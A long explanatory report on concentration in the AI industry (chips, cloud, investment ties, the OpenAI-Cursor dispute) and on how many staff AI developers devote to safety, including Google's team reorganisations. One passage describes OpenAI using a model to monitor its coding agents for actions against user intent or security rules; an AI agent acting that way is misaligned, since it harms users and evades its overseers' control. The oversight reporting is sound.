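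A cheap model that comes close to existing ones does not contradict Amodei's prediction, which was about what leading developers would spend on the next generation. A figure for one training run also leaves out the cost of the research behind it. The data argument is incomplete too, because a firm that starts now cannot gather some of the text that the leaders collected freely a few years ago. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software, according to a survey cited by Korinek and Vipra. Google and Meta, however, can still train on material from their own platforms.

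Even so, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds a 63-fold gap in training costs between Chinese and other providers. It finds no statistically significant difference in the price of computing, so it attributes the gap to mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Computing prices may still differ, but a gap this large suggests that engineering can replace a good deal of spending.

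Falling prices make it cheaper for other companies to build applications, but they also raise the number of tokens a developer must sell to recover its training cost. The developer in the earlier example needed to sell 500 trillion tokens at $4 per million, but would need to sell 1,000 trillion at $3. Low prices can therefore protect large developers from new competitors. In the data behind *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a model that cost ten times as much to train sold at only about 2.7 times the price. Developers of expensive models seem to rely on volume to recover the rest.

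Customers can weaken a leading firm by using several suppliers. Cursor, a popular coding tool, let its users choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and added models of its own. Switching is easy in such a tool but harder for someone who pays a flat monthly subscription for one chatbot, since a second subscription costs as much as the first however little they use it. Korinek and Vipra also count habit as an important protection for the leading firm.

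Imitation is the remaining force against concentration. Through distillation, a firm can train its model on a better model's answers without seeing that model's parameters. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had trained on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of doing the same. Leading firms respond by forbidding this in their contracts and by keeping their work secret. Most laboratories described their model designs fairly openly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but competition has since ended that practice.

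By one estimate, these forces have outweighed the others so far. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for companies selling access to language models fell 54%, from 4,558 in early 2023 to about 2,090 in early 2026. It classifies the market as moderately concentrated, which is correct under the older American threshold, but the market is still highly concentrated under the current one.

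### Chips and the purchase of Hugging Face

Control is most concentrated in the supply of AI chips, where Korinek and Vipra describe near-monopolies in design, manufacture and manufacturing equipment. Nvidia, an American company, leads in design. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can supply. A developer could switch cloud companies and still depend on the same three firms.

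In February 2024 the bank Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip, but this figure excludes others, such as Google's tensor processing units, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips was lower. In late 2026 Reuters still described Nvidia as having the largest share, without giving a percentage, in a report NDTV carried as *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

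Nvidia now has more serious competitors than in 2024. Google, which used to keep its chips for its own data centres and cloud customers, now also sells them to other data-centre operators. Those sales contributed meaningfully to its growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AMD, another American chip designer, has signed deals worth billions with several laboratories and cloud companies. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips. These alternatives weaken Nvidia's dominance in chip design, but they add less competition in manufacturing because the designers rely on the same few factories.

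When chips are scarce, the seller's choice of whom to supply first can decide who trains the next model. According to two anonymous people cited in Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, US Department of Justice investigators have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. The investigation is not evidence that Nvidia did anything wrong.

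Nvidia also agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website for publishing and downloading open-weight models, for about $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's investors, and up to about $1 billion in shares is meant to persuade its employees to stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

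The Justice Department is looking into this purchase too. According to NDTV, its officials want to know whether owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of one of the main channels for distributing AI models. The site hosts millions of models and could, for example, rank those tuned for Nvidia's chips first, or make them easier to run than versions for a competitor's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to all chips, clouds and models. Hugging Face does not control the models, and publishers could move them elsewhere. But people go where the models are, so a single publisher would have little reason to leave first. Under Nvidia's ownership, open-weight models, which weaken the leading developers, would reach most of their users through a company that already supplies those developers with chips.

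### Cloud shares and capital spending

The cloud market is less concentrated than the chip market. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by TelecomTV. Total spending was $167.7 billion, 55% more than a year earlier. Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4% each, SpaceX with 3%, and Anthropic and the specialist firm CoreWeave with 2% each, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

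The squares of these eight shares add up to about 1,340, and the smaller firms that hold the remaining 24% of the market could add only about 50 more. Cloud infrastructure as a whole therefore falls below the American threshold for high concentration, and is very probably less concentrated than revenue from frontier models. This is somewhat reassuring for companies that need ordinary storage or web hosting. But AI services make up only about a third of the market, and far fewer companies can offer the very large groups of connected chips that frontier training requires.

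*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time that quarter. SpaceX's position may rest largely on one customer, Anthropic, which pays it $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, or about three-quarters of the value of a 3% market share. If both figures are right, Anthropic is buying a substantial amount of its compute from the owner of xAI, a direct competitor.

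Capital spending shows how much it costs to own this capacity instead of renting it. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the companies' forecasts for 2026:

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (his estimate) | $170 billion |
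| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Most of this spending pays for chips and data centres, but some is not for AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone. That is nearly eight times what Anthropic and OpenAI together took in from customers.

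Even these companies are running short of cash from their own businesses. Amazon, Google and Meta's combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Only Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion with backing from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. SpaceX budgeted $88.1 billion for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027.

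A new developer can avoid spending sums like these by renting computing capacity, but it then depends on a cloud company that may sell a competing model. The cloud companies also decide which customers come first when capacity runs short. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that customers were using new capacity almost as fast as his company could install it.

### What investors and suppliers get

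Many of the firms that supply compute also own part of the developers that buy it. The largest known ties are these:

| Investor or supplier | Developer | Kind of tie | What the investor or supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Shares, cloud contract | 24% of the equity; $10 billion of revenue in one quarter |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Anthropic | Shares, cloud contracts | Part of any rise in value; cloud sales; Claude to offer their own customers |
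| Nvidia | OpenAI and Anthropic | Shares, chip supply | Part of any rise in value; demand for its chips |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | Data-centre rental | A reported $1.25 billion a month |
| Alibaba, Tencent | Moonshot and Baichuan (China) | Shares, as of 2024 | A stake in possible competitors |

Equity gives an investor a share of the company's value and usually votes, but those votes bring little control at the two largest independent developers. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's founders and a trust choose its board between them. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia can therefore profit from these companies but cannot dismiss their managers.

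A revenue share gives the investor or supplier part of the developer's sales, whether or not the developer makes a profit. Cloud companies receive something similar when they resell a model and keep part of the price. OpenAI's early investors instead had a right to a share of profits up to a limit. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019 and could reportedly receive up to 100 times that sum before further profits went to the nonprofit. Microsoft now holds ordinary shares.

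An exclusive deal can give a supplier more power over a company than owning shares in it. Microsoft's early investment made it OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI once Microsoft was developing competing models. The arrangement has since loosened, and by August 2026 developers could reach OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Exclusivity can also bind investors, as when OpenAI asked its own, including Nvidia, in October 2024 not to fund its rivals. Nvidia now backs Anthropic too, so the restriction either lapsed or never fully applied.

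These ties make it easier for new developers to get started, because few other investors can offer both billions of dollars and chips. They also make investment and revenue figures harder to interpret, because when a chip company invests in a developer that then buys its chips, part of the investment returns as revenue. A fall in demand for AI would then hurt both firms at once, leaving the chip company less able to rescue the developer.

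Some deals have ended a competitor's independence without a purchase. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and paid the company $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept, as did Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra link these deals to the rising cost of training, which smaller firms could no longer afford alone.

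### Choosing who may use the best models

A developer that sells its model to other companies and also makes its own applications is both supplier and competitor. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyses this position with a formal model of foreclosure, the economists' term for using control of an essential input to weaken a competitor. The developer can do this without refusing access outright, by answering a rival's requests more slowly, limiting their number, or keeping the newest version of the model for its own products for a few months.

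Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer earns $3 a month from each of 100 people who use its model through a rival's coding tool, and $10 a month from each user of its own tool. Withdrawing the model from the rival would lose it $300 a month, so it gains only if more than 30 of the 100 move to its own tool. If the rival can offer another developer's model that is just as good, few people will move and the withdrawal will lose money. *The Inference Bottleneck* assumes a single dominant supplier, although it counts three major ones in April 2026, so it probably overstates the danger while the leading models are similar in quality. The danger grows if one developer pulls ahead.

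Selective access to a new model can have the same effect without any intent to harm. Before releasing GPT-4 to the public in 2023, OpenAI gave early access to some companies, including the language-learning firm Duolingo, the payments company Stripe and the bank Morgan Stanley. Korinek and Vipra point out that this gave these companies an advantage over their competitors. The advantage is probably larger with a model such as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic has limited to vetted organisations because it can find and exploit flaws in software. Banks that Anthropic has approved can use the model to help repair their systems, but other banks cannot buy it.

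Anthropic has a good safety reason for that limit, but outsiders see only which customers got access, so they would find it hard to tell whether a commercial interest also played a part. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing from the rules for public utilities, which require a supplier to treat similar customers alike. Such a rule for restricted models could still allow security checks, but the developer would have to state its criteria and apply the same ones to competitors and partners.

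### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

The clearest recent case of a refusal to supply began on 14 August 2026, when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company that makes Cursor. SpaceX already owned xAI, so Cursor now belonged to a competitor of OpenAI, one of Cursor's main suppliers. OpenAI also competes with Cursor through its own coding product, Codex.

Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also said it had a new level of responsibility for how customers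 used Astra, its forthcoming model. Cursor would keep access to existing models until the deadline but would get no new ones.

The stated reasons have some merit, because a supplier has cause to worry about giving more of its output to a competitor that has already trained on it. But OpenAI would also have gained if programmers had left Cursor for Codex, so that may also have been a motive.

The immediate damage to Cursor would have been small. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of users' traffic, a figure he had an interest in understating. Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in Cursor. Users could also have bought access directly from OpenAI and connected it to Cursor. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), they would have paid separately for each use, and the connection would not have worked with automatic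 code completion or background agents. The refusal to supply future models was probably the more serious threat, because a tool that offers a choice of models loses much of its appeal without the best one, and which model is best can change within months.

OpenAI did not carry out the plan. On 12 November it extended access without naming a new deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that on 2 December OpenAI announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, so SpaceX has more access than before the dispute. OpenAI said that the agreement contained stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made it possible. Neither company disclosed the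 financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

OpenAI has not explained what changed its mind. Clubic repeats several guesses from TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, while SpaceX may have wanted to keep a major supplier for a product it had just bought for $60 billion, and to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. These explanations are plausible but unconfirmed. Without seeing the text of the protections, outsiders cannot judge whether the protections met the concerns OpenAI raised in August or whether money mattered more.

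The reversal suggests that competition limited OpenAI's power. Cursor had other suppliers, and OpenAI stood to lose sales and influence over a tool that many programmers use daily. But Cursor's new owner was one of the richest companies in the industry, with data centres that other developers want to rent. A small company given the same notice would have had ten or eleven weeks to find another model and much less to offer OpenAI in return.

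## How many people work on AI safety inside the companies

When a journalist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic how many people they employ on safety, all three declined to say. Outsiders have had to estimate from job titles, staff pages and research papers, and their results differ widely. For Anthropic, a 2025 count gives 40 people and a March 2026 count gives 119, mainly because the two counts include different kinds of work.

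### A count from public profiles

The best-known estimate comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (18 March 2026). It gives 373 people working full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Mint reprinted the full column as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

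Olson asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, to count the people doing safety-related work. The firm crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. The work it counted included aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and stopping them from sending users into psychosis, so the total covers more than alignment research.

The method can overcount or undercount safety staff. Glass.ai deliberately searched widely and included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties. Some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000 employees. The search would also miss a researcher whose profile doesn't mention safety and who appears in no article or staff page that does. Olson accepts that the count probably misses some relevant staff at each company.

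Even a large undercount would leave the share small. If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the true number would be 746, or 6.8% of the workforce of 11,000. For the share to reach a tenth, Glass.ai would need to have missed about two out of every three. But the 11,000 also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so safety staff would make up a larger share of researchers and engineers alone, which is arguably the better comparison for technical work.

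Anthropic's 119 is the only figure in the column for a single company. The available figure for Anthropic's total staff at the time is doubtful. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous web page that relays press reports, put the total at about 1,500 in March 2026, which would mean that 8% of staff worked on safety.

Anthropic's own accounts suggest that 1,500 is too low. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, revenue rose 1,206% to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it was about $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. The article gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million over the latest twelve months and $1.4 million over the twelve before. If the earlier period ended in September 2025, dividing $2.5 billion by $1.4 million gives about 1,800 employees. The real total must have been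 higher, because the $2.5 billion covers only nine of the twelve months. By that reckoning, the 119 were less than 7% of Anthropic's staff in March 2026, and probably a good deal less, since the company had 5,300 employees when it listed its shares in November.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. xAI did not reply. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

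Anthropic has a point. If 400 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would do the work of 40 full-time people, and a search for full-time safety staff would miss them all. But outsiders cannot check such a claim, and a company could count almost anything that makes a product more reliable as safety work.

### A count of researchers worldwide

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a much narrower definition of safety work but covers the whole world. It lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. The total for 2025 is about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022.

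The post lists 90 technical safety researchers at frontier developers, or 15% of the technical field: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. By this count, the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50, had a larger technical safety staff than any developer. The non-technical list adds 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has no entry for Anthropic or Meta, although both have people who do such work.

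The post describes its estimates as intuitive guesses, based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and its published work and the people associated with it. The guesses for the large developers started partly from their research agendas and papers. The post counts only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. This excludes nearly everyone who bans abusive accounts, protects the model parameters or fixes safety faults in products, as well as researchers who split their time between safety and other projects.

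Several commenters objected that the numbers were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. Another was surprised by the small figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the author agreed that both might be underestimates because the companies had grown quickly.

A more general objection was that the post gave consistently higher figures for past years than its 2022 predecessor did. The reader argued that if the author keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, the true present total is probably 50–100% higher than the post's estimate. That would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people. The author replied that the new post covers more organisations, which supports the objection, but also calculates past staffing differently, which would raise the old figures even if nobody had been overlooked.

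The 2022 post assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size, while the 2025 post assumes that each has had its current size since it was founded. The 2025 post therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010, when DeepMind was founded. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, compared with the post's figure of about 50.

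This assumption strongly affects the post's most quoted result, that technical safety staff grow by 21% a year. Since no organisation on the list ever changes size, all the growth comes from the founding of new ones. The three developers that existed in 2021 have a combined 85 technical safety staff in both 2021 and 2025, and Meta's new team brings the 2025 total to 90. The 21% is a rough measure of how fast people have founded safety organisations, weighted by the size of those organisations today. It does not show whether the safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic grew or shrank.

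### Fifteen or two hundred at OpenAI

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of Olson's column, puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. Neither figure appears in the column, though readers could easily mistake them for part of the Glass.ai count. Mentat says only that others had reported the xAI figure, and it gives no source for the OpenAI figure. It also says the counting method is undisclosed, but the column describes it.

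The figure of 200 for OpenAI could still be roughly right. If Anthropic had 119 safety staff, OpenAI 200 and xAI three, Google DeepMind would have had the remaining 51 of the 373. The Glass.ai count for Anthropic is about three times the figure in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The same ratio would be 1.7 for Google DeepMind and 13 for OpenAI. A wider definition of safety might explain a threefold difference, but a thirteenfold difference would need another explanation as well.

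OpenAI needs many people to deal with misuse, account security and users in distress, partly because ChatGPT has a huge audience. Glass.ai looked for such people, but the forum post left them out. Anthropic has far fewer consumers, so it may need fewer of these staff per researcher.

The narrow group at OpenAI had also lost people. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's statement in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, had left the company. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have replaced them since, but it makes a low figure for 2025 more believable for a company of OpenAI's size.

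Even so, the estimate of 15 was probably too low. In 2026 OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute a list of eight subteams and projects in technical safety research, including interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and the control of AI systems. Fifteen people would average fewer than two for each. Some people may work on several of them, and OpenAI may have hired more researchers after the forum post appeared, so the list doesn't provide a better estimate. A research staff of several dozen, within a wider safety staff of perhaps a few hundred, would fit this evidence, but no published count confirms it.

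### What the companies disclosed when asked

The list came from a survey for the institute's safety index, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026. The survey asked each company to name the teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and to estimate the number of technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) on each team. It told companies to count each person once, in their main team. Honest answers would have resolved much of the disagreement about definitions.

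Only Z.ai gave a number. It reported more than ten full-time-equivalent technical staff in its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules). Z.ai mentioned no team for longer-term research.

OpenAI named the heads of its two main groups, Johannes Heidecke for safety systems and Mia Glaese for alignment, but gave no staff numbers. Anthropic listed its alignment science, interpretability and safeguards teams, as well as a red team that attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses, and said there were more. Meta named one team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and another for AI security. Google DeepMind took part in the survey, but the published table shows no answer from it to this question.

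xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey. The institute credits Alibaba with a safety team for its Qwen models and a separate security team, but found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. That finding is compatible with a team of two or three people. It is also what one would expect if a somewhat larger team published nothing and the company answered no questions.

| Developer | Technical research FTEs in 2025, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Wider safety staff in March 2026, from Glass.ai | Answer to the Future of Life Institute, mid-2026 |
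|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | No separate figure in the column | Eight subteams and projects, no staff numbers |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | No separate figure in the column | No answer shown |
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 | Four named teams and "more", no staff numbers |
| Meta | 5 | Outside the count | Two named teams, no staff numbers |
| xAI | No entry | No separate figure in the column | No survey returned |
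| Z.ai | No entry | Outside the count | More than 10 |

Team names show which subjects a company considers important enough to organise people around, and a later survey could reveal that a team has disappeared. But they don't show how many people are on each team, so a company can halve its safety staff without changing the list.

People can also leave a company's headcount but keep working in the field. OpenAI told the institute that its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had moved to the OpenAI Foundation as head of AI resilience. The Foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with resilience as a core area, and some of the money will pay for independent testing and safety research. Zaremba's move would lower a count of OpenAI's employees, and that count would exclude any researchers the Foundation funds elsewhere.

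Automation further weakens the link between headcount and work done. OpenAI uses one of its most capable models to review the actions of its internal coding agents, which produce more records than the company could hire people to read. The model alerts staff when an agent seems to act against a user's intent or the company's security rules. According to Mint, Anthropic says its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The volume of code is a poor measure of useful work, especially safety work, but if AI speeds up building models more than checking them, a safety team could fall behind even if it keeps all its staff.

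Compute would be a useful second measure of a team's capacity. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research when it set up its Superalignment team, which it dissolved within a year. According to the column in Mint, the promise was part of a grand gesture towards responsible AI. It was also unusually easy to test in principle, because an auditor could verify a percentage of compute from data centre records.

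### Rising numbers and falling shares

A company can hire more safety staff every year while they become a smaller part of the company. If safety staff grow at a yearly rate g and total staff at a rate h, the safety share after t years is:

share after t years = share today × ((1 + g) / (1 + h))^t

This calculation uses the forum post's 21% for g, despite its defects, and assumes 35% for h, the middle of the 30–40% range that a commenter on the post suggested for the growth of research on making AI more capable. Over five years, safety staff would multiply by 1.21⁵, or 2.6, and total staff by 1.35⁵, or 4.5, so the safety share would fall by about 42%.

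Applied to Olson's totals, these rates give:

| | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 373 | about 970 |
| All staff | 11,000 | about 49,300 |
| Safety share | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Other employees per safety employee | 28 | 50 |

It is accurate to call this either a large expansion of safety work or a steady decline in its priority, and which description is more useful depends on the work. A method for detecting deception in a model takes about as much effort to invent whether the company has 1,000 employees or 10,000, so for basic research the number of people working on safety matters more than their share of the workforce. Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which earned its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024, came largely from a core team of about a dozen in a workforce of about 4,000, according to the column in Mint.

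Testing and monitoring, like misuse enforcement, take more staff as the business grows, unless the company automates them. A fall in the share of employees doing this work is therefore a warning sign, though it would be better to compare safety staff with the number of releases or users than with total staff.

No one knows how many people would be enough. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, its author compared the field with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and concluded that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem. The 3,000 figure came from a chatbot with web search. The comparison also holds only if making AI safe has a definite end, as reading a genome does, but each new generation of models may bring new faults.

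Actual growth at the leading developers has been much faster than 35%. Anthropic had about 40 employees in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, and 5,300 in November 2026, so its staff nearly tripled every year on average. In March 2026, OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, Intelligibberish reports. If it had 200 safety staff at the time, it would have needed to hire another 156 in nine months to keep their share constant.

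Anthropic's safety staff has almost certainly grown since 2022, which is a firmer conclusion than any of the industry-wide estimates allow. Even if all 40 of its employees had worked on safety in 2022, the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found in March 2026 would be about three times as many. A few of the 119 may be temporary fellows or outside bounty hunters, but Anthropic says the total is too low.

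The share of Anthropic's employees who work on safety has almost certainly fallen since 2022. It was below 7% in March 2026, by Glass.ai's count. The 2022 share could have been that low only if no more than two of the 40 employees worked on safety, which isn't credible for a company that says it began as a safety research lab. If Glass.ai missed half of Anthropic's safety staff, the 2026 share could have been as high as 13%, but even that would match the 2022 share only if about five of the 40 had worked on safety.

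Safety staff at Anthropic grew more slowly than the company. At OpenAI, some evidence supports "shrinking", but only for researchers who worked on AGI safety, and only up to August 2024. There is no earlier count to compare with the latest one for OpenAI's safety staff as a whole, or for safety staff at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Glass.ai total is a single measurement, and the forum post treats every team's size as constant, so neither can show a trend for the industry. Neither the claim that safety teams are shrinking across the industry nor the companies' claim that they are growing has been proven.

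Developers could show how many people work on AI safety with fairly modest disclosures. Each could answer the Future of Life Institute's question with numbers for two dates a year apart, and give its total staff on the same dates. It would need to count misuse enforcement, security and policy staff separately from researchers, and contractors and temporary fellows separately from employees. The share of compute that safety researchers actually used would show whether they had the means to do their work.

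The developers would also have to say how many people joined each team from outside the company, how many left, and how many were moved in by a reorganisation. If a safety team grows from 200 people to 250 in a year, its capacity has increased if the company hired 50 researchers, but not if it moved 50 engineers from a product group and they kept their old tasks.

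## Ethics and responsible-AI teams at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter

Developers rarely publish staff counts, so outsiders learn about their ethics and safety teams mostly when a company closes or moves one. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter all had responsible-AI teams before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by early 2024 each had split or closed at least one. Reporters often hear about such changes from employees who oppose them, while hardly anyone leaks news of hiring. The public record therefore probably overrepresents cuts relative to expansions.

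### Google's ethics researchers, 2020 to 2024

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for showing that facial recognition identifies white people more accurately than Black people, co-led Google's Ethical AI research team with Margaret Mitchell. She left in early December 2020 after a conflict over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper that warned about the biases and costs of large language models, the technology on which Google later built Gemini. Executives had demanded that she retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru said the company then fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation, according to Fortune (2021).

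Members of Timnit Gebru's team criticised Google publicly. In February 2021 the company put another executive, Marian Croak, in charge of its responsible-AI research. Fortune reported that Megan Kacholia, who had dismissed Gebru, would no longer oversee the ethics researchers. A day later Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, saying she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and her supporters saw the dismissal as retaliation.

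The team lost only two people, but they were its founder and co-leader, and colleagues had reason to wonder which findings they could safely publish. In response, Croak said in May 2021 that Google would double its staff of responsible-AI researchers to 200 over the following years. That figure was a hiring target and covered many more people than the Ethical AI team.

A separate team called Responsible Innovation checked Google's projects against the company's published AI principles. Early in 2024 its founder, Jen Gennai, left her post as director, and Google split the team of about 30 people. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED story that relied partly on anonymous sources, reports that 90% of the staff, about 27 people, moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, while the rest stayed where they were. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The effect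 of the split depended on whether the people who moved still had time to review projects.

In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google said it was investing more in testing. The company announced no job losses and expected the changes to clarify who was accountable for what.

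### The transfer of DeepMind's responsibility team in 2026

In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team is now part of global affairs, the division that runs lobbying and public policy. The move was part of a wider reorganisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Many other outlets covered the transfer, but several relay the Journal's report, so the number of articles adds little confirmation.

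The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. It therefore combines dangerous-capability evaluation with much of the work that other companies give to an ethics team. Mistakes could lead to the release of a dangerous model or to psychological harms that weapons tests would not detect.

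Drecksler writes that staff told managers the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams are building. DIGITIMES also reports a concern that the team would become worse at finding cybersecurity threats in new models. Some members asked to move to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but the company refused.

Testers need to be able to run a model, with enough compute to run it thousands of times. An anonymous Daily News summary, *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, reports that the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources. If so, the team's move out of DeepMind preserves the kind of access that is easiest to measure.

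Early knowledge of what the engineers are doing is harder to preserve. Suppose, as an invented example, that a Gemini team decides in March to train its next model on laboratory protocols. A tester who hears of this in March has months to recruit biologists and design a human uplift trial. A tester who hears of it only when the finished model arrives in August may have two weeks, and will probably run whichever tests are ready. Both have full access to the model, but only the first is likely to find a problem in time for the engineers to change the training. Google could keep testers informed by inviting them to planning meetings, though it could withdraw an invitation more easily than it could move testers out of the engineers' organisation.

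The objection about independence is less clear-cut. Inside DeepMind, the testers answered to the executives who wanted to release the models they were testing. A different chain of command could make it easier for them to report bad news. But global affairs staff also have a stake in the results, because they have to persuade governments that Google's models are safe. A finding that Gemini can help someone poison people would make it harder for them to lobby against new rules. A team that reported to a board committee would avoid both pressures, but Google did not choose that.

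Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to shape safety across its models and products. This fits an earlier reorganisation in 2024, when trust and safety, already part of global affairs, took in most of the Responsible Innovation staff. The new arrangement may therefore put the weapons testers beside colleagues who see how people misuse Google's products. But Google had given nearly the opposite reason for moving its responsible-AI teams into DeepMind two years before the new arrangement, when it wanted them near the engineers. The 90 people may not be the same ones who moved in 2024, but the two decisions still reflect different judgements about which colleagues a safety team most needs to work near.

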